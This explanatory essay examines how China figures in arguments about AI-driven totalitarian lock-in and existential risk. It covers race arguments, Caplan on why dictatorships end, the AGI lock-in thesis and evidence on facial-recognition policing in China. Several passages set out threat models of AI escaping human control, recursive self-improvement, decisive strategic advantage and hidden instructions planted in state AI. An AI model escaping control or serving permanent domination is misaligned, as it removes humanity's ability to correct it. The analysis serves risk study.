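# How rival states such as China figure in arguments about existential and totalitarian AI risk

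## The arguments in outline

States, above all the United States and China, now compete over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the debate about its dangers concerns what a rival government might do with it. Such a government could use AI to make its rule permanent or extend it over the world. Its laboratories could lose control of an AI system and endanger everyone. And if other countries slow down out of caution, the rival may take the lead. Writers in English who make these claims usually have China's government in mind, and they often make all of them together. The claims matter for decisions such as whether to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies and how long to test a system before releasing it.

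### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for indefinite periods, and can run in many copies at once. In a January 2026 essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million such minds appearing around 2027. He then asks what would follow if that country had hostile goals of its own and, separately, if a dictator controlled it.

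The worry about hostile goals concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop the system. If developers can still switch off a misaligned system, they can treat the misalignment as a fault to repair.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists extinction beside three fates in which humanity survives: it never reaches technological maturity, it reaches maturity in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or it reaches a good position and later ruins it. Bostrom treats all four as comparably serious. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also finds extinction too narrow to cover every case that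 matters. An irreversible dystopia therefore counts, and the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* gives permanent global totalitarianism as a standard example alongside extinction. A dictatorship that lasts for centuries in one country, or a world dictatorship that falls after fifty years, would be terrible but would not meet the definition unless it also destroyed humanity's longer prospects.

Authoritarian rulers monopolise political power and punish challengers, but leave much of work, family and belief alone. Totalitarian rulers seek control over nearly all of public and private life. The UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* summarises the political theorist Hannah Arendt's view that totalitarianism aims at total domination and the end of human spontaneity.

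The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) rules the People's Republic of China. Its leaders direct the government and command the armed forces. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, also places the country's AI laboratories under the party's "jurisdiction and control". How far that control reaches in practice is disputed. The word "China" can mean the party, the state, a Chinese company or the country's 1.4 billion people.

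### Argument A: domination

The first argument is about what a rival would do with AI that works as its owners wish.

- A1. Whoever leads in AI may gain lasting power over everyone else.
- A2. A rival regime with that power would use it to entrench totalitarian rule.
- A3. That would be far worse than a future in which our side leads.
- A4. The rival is trying to take the lead, and could succeed.
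- A5. So our side must stay ahead.

A1 holds only if a lead in AI gives the leader power that outlasts the lead. If the follower catches up after two years, the leader must by then have done something that nobody can undo. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defends a strong version of this claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a couple of years' lead on superintelligence would mean complete military dominance, and that even months might be enough. A lead of that size is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic holds a weaker version, in which the contest over rules, norms and military strength continues with no finish line. On that view a country that loses the lead might win it back, so A5 is a reason for effort and investment, but not for accepting almost any risk.

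A2 assumes that the regime's AI obeys it and that the regime wants to use the AI in this way, at home, abroad or both. Aschenbrenner concedes that he does not know the CCP's intentions and argues from its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that repression at home does not make a government a threat to other countries, and points out that Amodei himself names the Chinese people as the most likely victims. Those victims still matter, but an American lead would not by itself stop the CCP from using somewhat older AI on its own citizens. Aschenbrenner even proposes that the United States, once certain of winning, offer not to interfere in China's affairs if Beijing accepts safety rules. That deal might protect the rest of the world while leaving totalitarian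 rule in place inside China.

A3 is a comparison, so evidence about one government cannot settle it. In 2025 Tomás B., a writer on the forum LessWrong, asked in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* whether anyone had justified the premise ("USG" is the US government). Commenters answered that American courts, voters and newspapers can check a government in ways that Chinese institutions cannot, and that the world would hear less about accidents in China. One of them also argued that people rarely get to choose between AGI in America and AGI in China, and that a more realistic choice is whether America gets AGI with China six to twelve months behind or three to six months behind. On that view, A3 depends on those few months making a large difference, which is harder to show than that one system of government is better than the other.

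A4 makes a claim about aims and a claim about means. In 2024 Aschenbrenner still placed the aim in the future, writing of what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI". By May 2026 Anthropic described the party as highly motivated to lead, citing the tens of billions of dollars Beijing had put into AI and semiconductors. But spending on AI need not be aimed at superintelligence. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a podcast episode from the same month, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution doubts that "race" is the right word. The episode contrasts an American push for AGI with a Chinese emphasis on practical uses and wide deployment. On means, Anthropic estimates that the best American systems are at least several months ahead of China's, but says such estimates are uncertain.

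Even if all four premises are true, A5 does not quite follow. Staying ahead must also be possible, and the effort must not create a danger as large as the one it averts, for instance by pushing our own laboratories into losing control of a system. Staying ahead can also mean holding the rival back rather than going faster. Much of what Anthropic recommends would do this, including tighter controls on chips and measures against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

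In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, who writes the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, attacks the whole case as an article of faith. He accuses Anthropic of unfounded confidence and of ignoring contrary evidence. That seems too harsh on A4, for which Anthropic offers figures, but it is fairer on A3, which the company mostly states as a conviction that democracies should lead.

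### Argument B: recklessness

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, start from a different fear. In Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) they recall that the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War came from a power station. At Chernobyl a flawed reactor design and operators' mistakes caused the accident, and an authoritarian government's bungling made it worse. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

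- B1. A capable enough AI system could escape human control and cause a catastrophe far beyond the country that built it.
- B2. The rival's developers and officials take less care than ours.
- B3. The rival will build systems capable enough for that carelessness to matter.
- B4. So the rival is the likelier source of such a catastrophe.

B1 is a technical claim about misalignment that applies to every developer. Someone who thinks control is easy has no reason to accept B, whatever they think of the CCP.

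B2 has the most evidence behind it, though the evidence is mixed. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. It also cites a US government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, against 8% for American models. These figures show weak protection against misuse by customers, but they are much less informative about whether a laboratory would lose control of its own system, which is what B2 is about. The China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and politics, adds that the economic goals of companies and provincial governments often override safety in practice, despite Xi Jinping's statements about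 balancing the two. Ding, however, told Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, that China has "a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. Those are mature industries with known ways of failing, so the record may not carry over to AI, but it does count against the idea that a one-party state must be careless with dangerous technology.

B3 is easy to overlook. A careless laboratory far behind the frontier may do harm, but it is unlikely to build the first system that nobody can stop. If American companies are several months ahead, they will face that danger first. B4 then holds only if the difference in care matters more than the difference in timing.

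A and B are also in tension, because a regime can rule through AI only if the systems obey it, and B is about systems that obey nobody. Someone can fear both, as Amodei does, but the more certain they are that the CCP would lose control of superintelligence, the less they can expect the CCP to govern the world with it.

### Argument C: futility

The everyday form of this argument is "If we don't build AGI, then China will". DMMF, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reported hearing it in nearly every discussion of pausing AI research and never seeing anyone seriously challenge it.

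- C1. If our side slows down, the rival will not.
- C2. The rival can reach the same capabilities without our help.
- C3. The delay would use up our lead.
- C4. A rival in the lead is worse than the danger that slowing down would reduce.
- C5. So slowing down is useless, or makes matters worse.

C1 implies that a rival will not slow down, either for its own reasons or by agreement. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also see how much it could gain by secretly racing ahead. Some replies to DMMF argued instead that the CCP might prefer a slower pace, because AI threatens its censorship or because the party worries about global catastrophes. A commenter who had spent almost a decade in China disagreed, and thought that a government loses nothing by talking about restraint while it is behind.

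DMMF doubted C2, given China's trouble obtaining chips. One reply was that the answer depends on the time frame, since China would very likely not build AGI within a year if left to itself but probably would within a century. A claim about C2 therefore means little without a date. Anthropic also holds that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones partly by distilling their models. If so, a pause at the American frontier would slow the Chinese laboratories somewhat too, because they would have less to copy.

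C3 follows from arithmetic. Suppose a laboratory stops for six months to make sure that its system is safe, the sort of delay Aschenbrenner thinks may be necessary. If its rival keeps its pace, a laboratory with a two-year lead restarts eighteen months ahead, while one with a two-month lead restarts four months behind. He therefore wants America to have a long lead, so that it can "cash in" part of it for safety. C4 has to rest on either A3 or B4, because without one of them "China will" is only a prediction and gives no reason to hurry.

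### Accepting one argument without the others

Ines, a hypothetical member of a committee in Washington, accepts argument A but rejects C because she thinks C3 is false. She believes that American laboratories lead China by eighteen months, and she proposes that they spend six of those months on testing before they train anything larger. When a colleague objects that China will catch up, she answers that a year's lead will remain.

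Paul finds argument A weak but accepts argument B, that a Chinese laboratory is more likely than an American one to lose control of its AI system. His staff draft a bill to cut off the laboratory's supply of chips, but he rejects it. He reasons that an escaped system would not stop at the border and that engineers who are afraid of falling behind will test less. He proposes instead to share testing methods with the Chinese laboratory and open a line for reporting accidents.

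The disagreement between Paul and his staff has real counterparts. In the newsletter piece *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Joe introduces the pair's work by suggesting that chip restrictions may make an AI disaster less likely. A CNAS (2022) commentary, published a year before Drexel and Kelley's article, also started from the danger of AI accidents but called on Washington and Beijing to reduce it together.

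### Why China, and the view from Beijing

The arguments fit a country that has laboratories near the frontier of AI, an authoritarian government and a strategic rivalry with the United States. Anthropic calls China the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing the frontier. Russia has the government and the rivalry but, by that assessment, lacks the laboratories. Britain has hosted leading AI research without raising fears of a British dictatorship. Smaller autocracies appear in the literature as a reason for better security rather than as competitors for the lead. Aschenbrenner worries that North Korea or Iran might steal a finished system and use it to develop weapons.

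A Chinese official could make argument A about the United States with few changes besides the names. A1 would stay the same. A2 would say that Washington would use its power to end the Chinese Communist Party's rule and dictate terms to everyone else. For A4, the official could cite American sources, since Anthropic wants to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be able to destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent before it can be used. One commenter under Tomás B.'s post already interprets American talk of a "Manhattan Project" for AI as a call for global domination. Chinese officials' public complaints are narrower. Fortune (2025) reported that they attacked Western limits on access to AI around the time of a summit in Paris. But Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, after the company announced a model with unusual hacking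 skills in April 2026, that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

The two versions have the same form, so which one is right depends on A2 and A3, which concern what each government would do with such power and how bad that would be. Argument C is even easier to apply to both countries, because an official in either capital who believes the other will not slow down has the same reason to keep going.

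## How AI could make a totalitarian regime permanent

Premise A2 of the domination argument holds that a rival regime with enough power would use it to entrench totalitarian rule. To count as an existential catastrophe, that rule would have to be practically impossible to reverse, and no dictatorship has achieved this so far. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on the blog Econlib (2005) that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they didn't last long. Whether AI could help such a regime last longer depends on what ended the earlier ones.

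### How past dictatorships ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan argues that Hitler would have ruled for life if Germany had not lost the war, since he had no serious opponents at home and even his generals wanted a less aggressive policy. Stalin and Mao were less expansionist and did rule until they died, but their successors softened the system. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and let anti-Stalinists publish. The colleagues who removed him silenced that discussion but did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 the party was running short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms snowballed until the Soviet Union broke up. In China, Deng Xiaoping took power after Mao's death in 1976, handed farming back to households in practice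 and allowed markets. Caplan thinks China remained a dictatorship but stopped being totalitarian.

Caplan argues that communist regimes changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Many people credit economic failure instead, but he points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks the new leaders lost faith largely because they could compare their countries with freer ones. News of the difference leaked in, and senior officials were the most likely to see it for themselves. A regime can shut the world out, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A regime lasts only if its future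 leaders stay loyal to the system, but keeping up with rivals exposes those leaders to evidence against it.

There is little in this account about whether the armed forces will obey. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising, and within days a firing squad shot Nicolae Ceaușescu. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners attempted a coup to reverse Gorbachev's reforms, and it failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Caplan believes the Politburo could have saved the Soviet Union by considering only hardliners for the top job. He may be right about 1985, when it chose Gorbachev, but by 1991 the hardliners also needed soldiers who would obey them, and they didn't have enough.

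### What AI might change

Armed drones and robots that run without a human operator would not refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler who now depends on hundreds of thousands of soldiers and police could depend instead on the much smaller group that builds, repairs and commands the machines. That group would shrink further if AI took over maintenance. Automation could also weaken strikes, because a government whose income comes from factories without workers loses little when people stay at home. Plotters in a democracy could also use armed machines to seize power.

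Caplan argues that surveillance like the telescreen in George Orwell's *1984*, a television that watches its viewers, would make dissent easier to root out but would not make a totalitarian regime last much longer. Totalitarian states were already extremely stable while their leaders believed in them. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a nation afraid. The people who ended the system were closet sceptics who rose through the party, and street cameras do not identify such people. Caplan therefore worried more about brain scans, drugs that make people docile, genetic screening of party members and medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely.

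AI might also help protect a regime from disloyal officials. Secret police forces have always collected more than their staff could read, but language models can go through every message an official has sent in thirty years. It is unclear whether they could identify a future reformer like Gorbachev who had spent those years professing loyalty. A regime could also replace officials with AI systems. An automated censor or prosecutor can't defect or lose faith in the party after a trip abroad. But this route to permanent rule works only if developers solve the alignment problem from the regime's point of view, by making the system pursue the regime's goals even in situations that nobody foresaw.

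Obedient machines would not ensure that a ruler's successors keep his policies either. Suppose a general secretary who commands a perfectly loyal robot army dies. If the army obeys whoever holds the office, a reformist successor can liberalise faster than Gorbachev did, because no hardliner can mount a coup. To make his policies permanent, the first ruler would have to give the machines goals that no successor could change. He would then be unable to change them himself, at least after handing over control, and rulers who have spent their lives gathering power may not want to give it up to a machine.

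### Caplan's odds and Ord's dystopia

Caplan puts the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last a thousand years or more, at 5%. He repeated the figure on Econlib (2008). He admits that it involves guesswork and gives it because explicit numbers make disagreements clearer. His conditional estimates are more informative than the headline:

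- 3% if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate and parents remain free to use it as they like;
- 10% if the same technology comes with extensive government regulation;
- 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the thousand years;
- 25% if it falls to one.

Caplan's estimate varies 250-fold with the number of countries, far more than it varies with the technology. If the only possibilities were a constant number of countries and a single world state, his 5% would imply about a one-in-five chance of a world state. This inference is rough, because the number could also fall without reaching one. Caplan expected a world state to grow slowly and by consent, much as the European Union did, and he feared that alarm about global dangers would speed it up. His figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk from AI, and an even poorer one to the risk from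 the CCP.

The philosopher Toby Ord treats the same danger as one kind of existential catastrophe, which he describes in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) as a way for humanity to get locked into a bad set of futures. Extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation are two other kinds. In an "unrecoverable dystopia", civilisation survives in a terrible form that has little or no value and that nobody can change. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gave the example of "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has risen to global power and holds people in extremely narrow lives.

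Ord sorts dystopias by who wants them, according to the EA Forum's summary. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most or all people want a desired one. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, classes a stable global dictatorship as enforced. Caplan points out that drugs or genetic engineering might produce a population that wants whatever its government asks, and such a regime could give up most of its brutality. It would then count as "desired" in Ord's scheme, but would be no easier to leave.

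Ord's standard is also stricter than Caplan's. A world dictatorship that fell after twelve hundred years would count towards Caplan's 5%, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered. If Caplan's 5% is right, the chance that a permanent world dictatorship begins in the next thousand years is at most 5%.

### The argument for lock-in lasting millions of years

The regimes Caplan describes survive by keeping each new generation loyal. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove this dependence on successive generations. They claim only that lock-in would become technically feasible, not that anyone will attempt it.

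1. An institution can store a detailed record of its goals in digital form and keep it free of errors for as long as it likes.
2. AGI can apply the record. A written constitution needs interpreters, and each generation reads it differently. An institution with AGI could store the interpreter as well, either as an AI system with the right goals or as a working simulation of a founder's brain, and consult it whenever something new came up.
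3. The interpreter need not drift. The institution can run many copies, compare their judgements and reset any copy that departs from the original.
4. AGI can also do the institution's work, including its policing and defence, so the institution no longer relies on people whose loyalties change.
5. If no outside power can destroy the institution, little is left that could end it. Copies in many places would survive a local disaster. The institution could then pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

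Simple arithmetic supports the first step. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a file, and any given point in each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, independently of the other copies. Once a year, the institution compares the copies and keeps the majority version at each point. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are corrupted at the same point, and the probability of that is 3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³, or about 0.03%. More copies and more frequent checks reduce this probability very quickly. Engineers already protect data in this way.

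The later steps are much less certain. Majority voting corrects independent errors, but not a flaw in the original that every copy shares. If developers gave the stored interpreter slightly wrong goals, comparing the copies would not reveal the mistake. The institution might still be stable, but it would pursue something its founders never wanted. Someone also has to choose the goals. A dictator could do this alone, but members of a ruling committee who disagree about doctrine, or about each other, would have to settle their disagreements permanently, since whoever lost would have no second chance.

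The fifth step requires the absence of a dangerous rival, which AI alone doesn't provide. *What is lock-in* reports a 2021 definition by Riedel that includes this condition. He begins with a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If the singleton is an AGI whose values do not change, those values are locked in, and the lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originates on Earth.

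Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* identifies lock-in as one of the weakest points in its author's own series of essays on why this century may matter so much. It calls the series' treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that it lacked an in-depth technical report. The 2022 paper partly fills that gap. It makes a good case that an institution could preserve its goals if people can build AGI that reliably has the goals they choose, but it doesn't show how likely any government is to reach a position where the argument applies.

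### Evidence from China

No government has AGI, so there is no direct evidence about whether it would make a regime permanent. Economists have been able to measure whether present-day AI helps a one-party state keep order. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied facial recognition in China. They took 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports worldwide. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one, from 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

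The economists first tested whether unrest leads to purchases. They compared each prefecture (the level of government below the province) with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures spread around their average), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. An economic slump might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. That larger figure is a little fragile, because the method divides the data at random, and the median estimate over a hundred random divisions was 0.24. Either way, the police seem to respond to unrest by buying AI. They also bought more high-resolution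 cameras, and a year after buying AI they hired fewer officers, with more of the recruits in desk jobs.

Whether the technology works is harder to test, since police buy it in the places where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at how prefectures with different amounts of it reacted to the same kind of weather. In simplified form, their model is

Unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × Weather + β₃ × (Weather × AI) + controls,

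where "AI" is the stock of security AI that the prefecture had bought by the previous quarter, and "Weather" measures how far conditions favoured protest. They estimated β₂ at about 0.92 and β₃ at about −0.23. So where the stock of AI was average, a one-standard-deviation rise in favourable weather went with a 0.92-standard-deviation rise in unrest, and where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the rise was about 0.69. The AI had removed a quarter of the effect. A larger combined stock of AI and cameras removed more than half, while cameras on their own made no detectable difference. AI that other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had bought did not have a significant effect either. This counts against the explanation that well-run places simply have both more technology and less protest.

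The result deserves moderate confidence. The estimate of β₃ is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size, and GDELT counts reports of unrest, so a lower count could partly reflect less news coverage. The economists reply that their findings look similar for events of differing political sensitivity, which censors would presumably treat differently. Their data also end before large language models came into wide use, so the study can't show what happens when police can use AI to read everyone's messages.

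The study also found that after a firm won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent above-median unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers. The chance that the firm would begin exporting tripled, and firms without contracts did not suffer. Beraja and colleagues see a possible cycle in which repression funds innovation that then strengthens repression. They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, and they note that other practices of autocracies, such as seizing entrepreneurs' property, could break the cycle.

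In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in American AI exports. This correlation does not show how much the purchases helped the governments that made them.

### Rulers deceived by their own data

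*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay by Farrell, Newman and Wallace, argues that AI may worsen a dictator's difficulty in getting accurate information. His subjects have good reason to hide what they think, and his officials have good reason to report success. AI seems to offer a way to learn what people want without the risk of an election or an open debate, but biased data distort AI systems everywhere, and the bias is harder to detect under authoritarian rule. In a democracy, if a hiring algorithm discriminates against a racial group, its members can notice, protest and seek redress with some chance of success. Under an authoritarian government, much of the bias stays hidden, especially from the people at the top. A model trained on censored text and data from frightened citizens will reproduce the ruler's own beliefs and make them seem more authoritative. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western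 Civilization Optimized* quotes the essay's conclusion that AI can "seriously undermine autocratic regimes" by reinforcing their ideologies and fantasies.

The mechanism is plausible, but a deceived ruler does not always fall. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Mao stayed in power for another decade and a half. This fits Caplan's observation that communist rule was very secure when its results were terrible. Bad information is more dangerous to a regime with competent rivals, because the regime can lose a war or fall behind. A world government with no rivals could survive being wrong about almost everything. According to the subtitle of the essay by Farrell and colleagues, AI "makes dictators more dangerous", which can be true whether or not it helps them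 stay in power.

A loyalty-scoring system would still fail if it were trained on the behaviour of officials who had all been pretending to be loyal. It would give the highest scores to the best pretenders, who are the closet sceptics Caplan thinks a regime most needs to find.

AI can also upset the balance of power inside a ruling party. After Stalin died, his colleagues had Lavrentiy Beria arrested and shot, partly because his control of the security services made him a danger to them all. A system that monitors every official would give the person who runs it similar power over the rest, so other leaders have reasons to keep it weak or divided. A party that relies on AI for policing must also trust its engineers not to plant hidden instructions in it. The more of the state the party hands to AI, the more it stands to lose if the AI is misaligned. A leadership that cares mostly about its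 own survival might therefore automate much less of the state than permanent rule seems to require.

### From quieter streets to permanent rule

Reducing protest is a long way from making a regime permanent. Imagine a regime that has a 1% chance of falling in any year. It has an even chance of lasting about 69 years. If AI cut the yearly risk by a quarter, that figure would rise to about 92 years, which is a disaster for the people who live through the extra 23 and still nothing like permanence. An even chance of lasting a thousand years needs a yearly risk below 0.07%, some fourteen times lower than at the start. (The quarter is borrowed from the Chinese study purely for illustration. That study measured reported unrest, and most unrest never threatens a government.)

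Risks from different sources also add up. If half of the 1% risk comes from protest and half from quarrels among leaders, eliminating protest only doubles the regime's expected life. The AI-tocracy findings therefore support the lock-in argument less than their name suggests. They show that AI helps suppress protest, but succession and elite splits did more to end totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China. To make a regime permanent, AI would have to reduce every important risk at once, and no technology yet exists to reduce the risk from succession.

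### One country or the whole world

A regime that rules only one country, as assumed so far, still has neighbours, and Caplan argues that neighbours are a large part of why totalitarian rule did not last. In 2008 he predicted that they would overwhelm a hermit state in the long run. North Korea is a partial counterexample, since the same family has ruled it since 1948 and its nuclear weapons now make it extremely risky for outsiders to remove the regime. AI could help other closed states survive if it let them invent what they once had to copy from abroad. Even so, permanent totalitarian rule in one country would not be an existential catastrophe as long as the rest of humanity kept its long-term potential.

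China's present government is in a different position from North Korea's. Caplan thinks authoritarian regimes face only a mild form of the totalitarian dilemma, because many of them give their citizens a reasonable standard of living and can safely let them see the outside world. He classed China after Mao as authoritarian. If he was right, AI may be more likely to help the CCP prolong one-party rule in a fairly open economy than to restore total control over private life. Anyone arguing for A2 needs a reason to expect the harsher outcome, such as evidence that the party would tighten its control if doing so became easier.

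The world of *1984*, where three totalitarian states divide the earth and fight one another endlessly, is a middle case between totalitarian rule of one country and of the whole world. Caplan thinks this arrangement would also be more stable than the twentieth century was, because officials who looked abroad would see only the same misery. He adds that each new independent country raises the chance that one of them will liberalise and make the others look bad. Chinese exports of surveillance AI matter here even if Beijing never controls the buyers, because each government that uses the technology to avoid reform leaves Chinese officials one fewer free country to compare with their own.

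A worldwide regime would have no rivals to defeat it, outgrow it or shelter its exiles. It could let science and the economy stagnate, which Caplan thinks would make it more secure. According to 80,000 Hours, such a regime would first have to gain dominance over a large part of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, resistance at home and social change. Caplan doubted that AI would help with the first step. Bostrom had suggested in a 2006 paper that a country might use a breakthrough in a technology such as AI to subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that the country could keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough to realign world politics.

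## From a lead in AI to control of the world

Caplan's doubt bears on premise A1 of the domination argument, that whoever leads in AI may gain lasting power over everyone else. The main term in this debate, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A member of the online reading group in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarised his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Being the strongest country is not enough. The United States was by far the strongest in 1995 but could not have dictated terms to Russia or China, which both had nuclear weapons. The definition also covers only what the leader could do, so a government might hold such an advantage and decline to use it.

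Getting from a lead in AI to control of the world takes several steps:

1. A country has better AI systems than anyone else.
2. Those systems speed up AI research, through recursive self-improvement, and the lead grows.
3. The country's government turns better AI into weapons, intelligence and industrial output that its rivals cannot match.
4. It finds a way to stop nuclear-armed rivals from retaliating.
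5. It decides to subdue everyone else, and acts before they catch up.

Suppose a country does have the lead. Someone who gives each of the four remaining steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should put the whole sequence at about 41%. At 60% each, the figure is 13%. A series of steps that each look likely can therefore be unlikely as a whole, though even a 13% chance would be alarming given the stakes.

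### What it means to lead

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei wrote that Chinese projects with a lead in AI would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) he finds the rest of Amodei's claim "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries can lead at the same time in different areas, such as benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing or getting institutions to use AI. For example, the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories.

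Bauschard wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to say what it would let China do. He asks whether the advantage is offensive or defensive, and whether it works reliably outside a benchmark, can beat the other side's countermeasures, can be deployed at scale, and will outlast the next model release. He accepts that some gaps would be a serious strategic advantage, for example if a Chinese system could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor recover from.

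These questions don't refute A1, but no one can answer them from a leaderboard. The best reply in defense of A1 is that one capability could produce most of the others. A country whose AI is best at AI research might soon be ahead in cyber operations, robotics and weapons design as well.

### How a lead could widen

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate AI research early, because the work requires no robots or laboratory benches, only reading papers, writing code and interpreting experiments. He estimated in 2024 that the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. By his account, human researchers had been making algorithms about three times more efficient each year, and automated ones would fit a decade of such progress into a year or less, a gain of about 100,000-fold.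 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe the same process with 10,000 copies of one AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human speed. They call it an "intelligence recursion" and think it could give one state an advantage that lasts for years or indefinitely.

The strongest conclusion comes from Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, in Thiessen's Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026). Brose says that if a country loses its lead in AI that keeps improving itself, the lead can be "never recoverable". In the Cold War, by contrast, if the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could catch up by building them faster.

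Whether he is right depends on how the pace of progress changes. Suppose two laboratories follow exactly the same path, one six months behind the other, and some measure of capability, such as the useful research a system can do per day, first doubles in four months. As long as every doubling takes four months, the leader stays ahead by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. That factor grows if each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, and shrinks if each takes 20% longer.

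| Months since the leader started | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 20% less time | Each doubling takes 20% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 74 | 1.9 |

The figure of 74 follows from the shrinking doubling times. The first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, so *n* doublings take 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 20(1 − 0.8ⁿ) months. By month 18 the leader has made about 10.3 doublings. The follower is where the leader was at month 12, with about 4.1. The leader is therefore 6.2 doublings ahead, which is a factor of 2^6.2, or about 74.

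The numbers are invented, and the assumptions behind them could easily be wrong. The formula implies infinitely many doublings before month 20, so something must stop the acceleration. If doubling times stop shrinking at two months, the six-month lead settles at a factor of 8, and if they stop at one month, it settles at 64. Copying matters just as much, because a follower who can reproduce whatever the leader had three months ago is behind by a factor of 17 at month 18 instead of 74, and one who steals the leader's latest model is not behind at all. A 74-fold advantage in research output also need not produce a similar advantage in military power.

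In all three columns, the follower remains six months behind. If the leader's progress levels off, the follower can reach the same level six months later. A widening gap may therefore give the leader only a limited time to make its power permanent.

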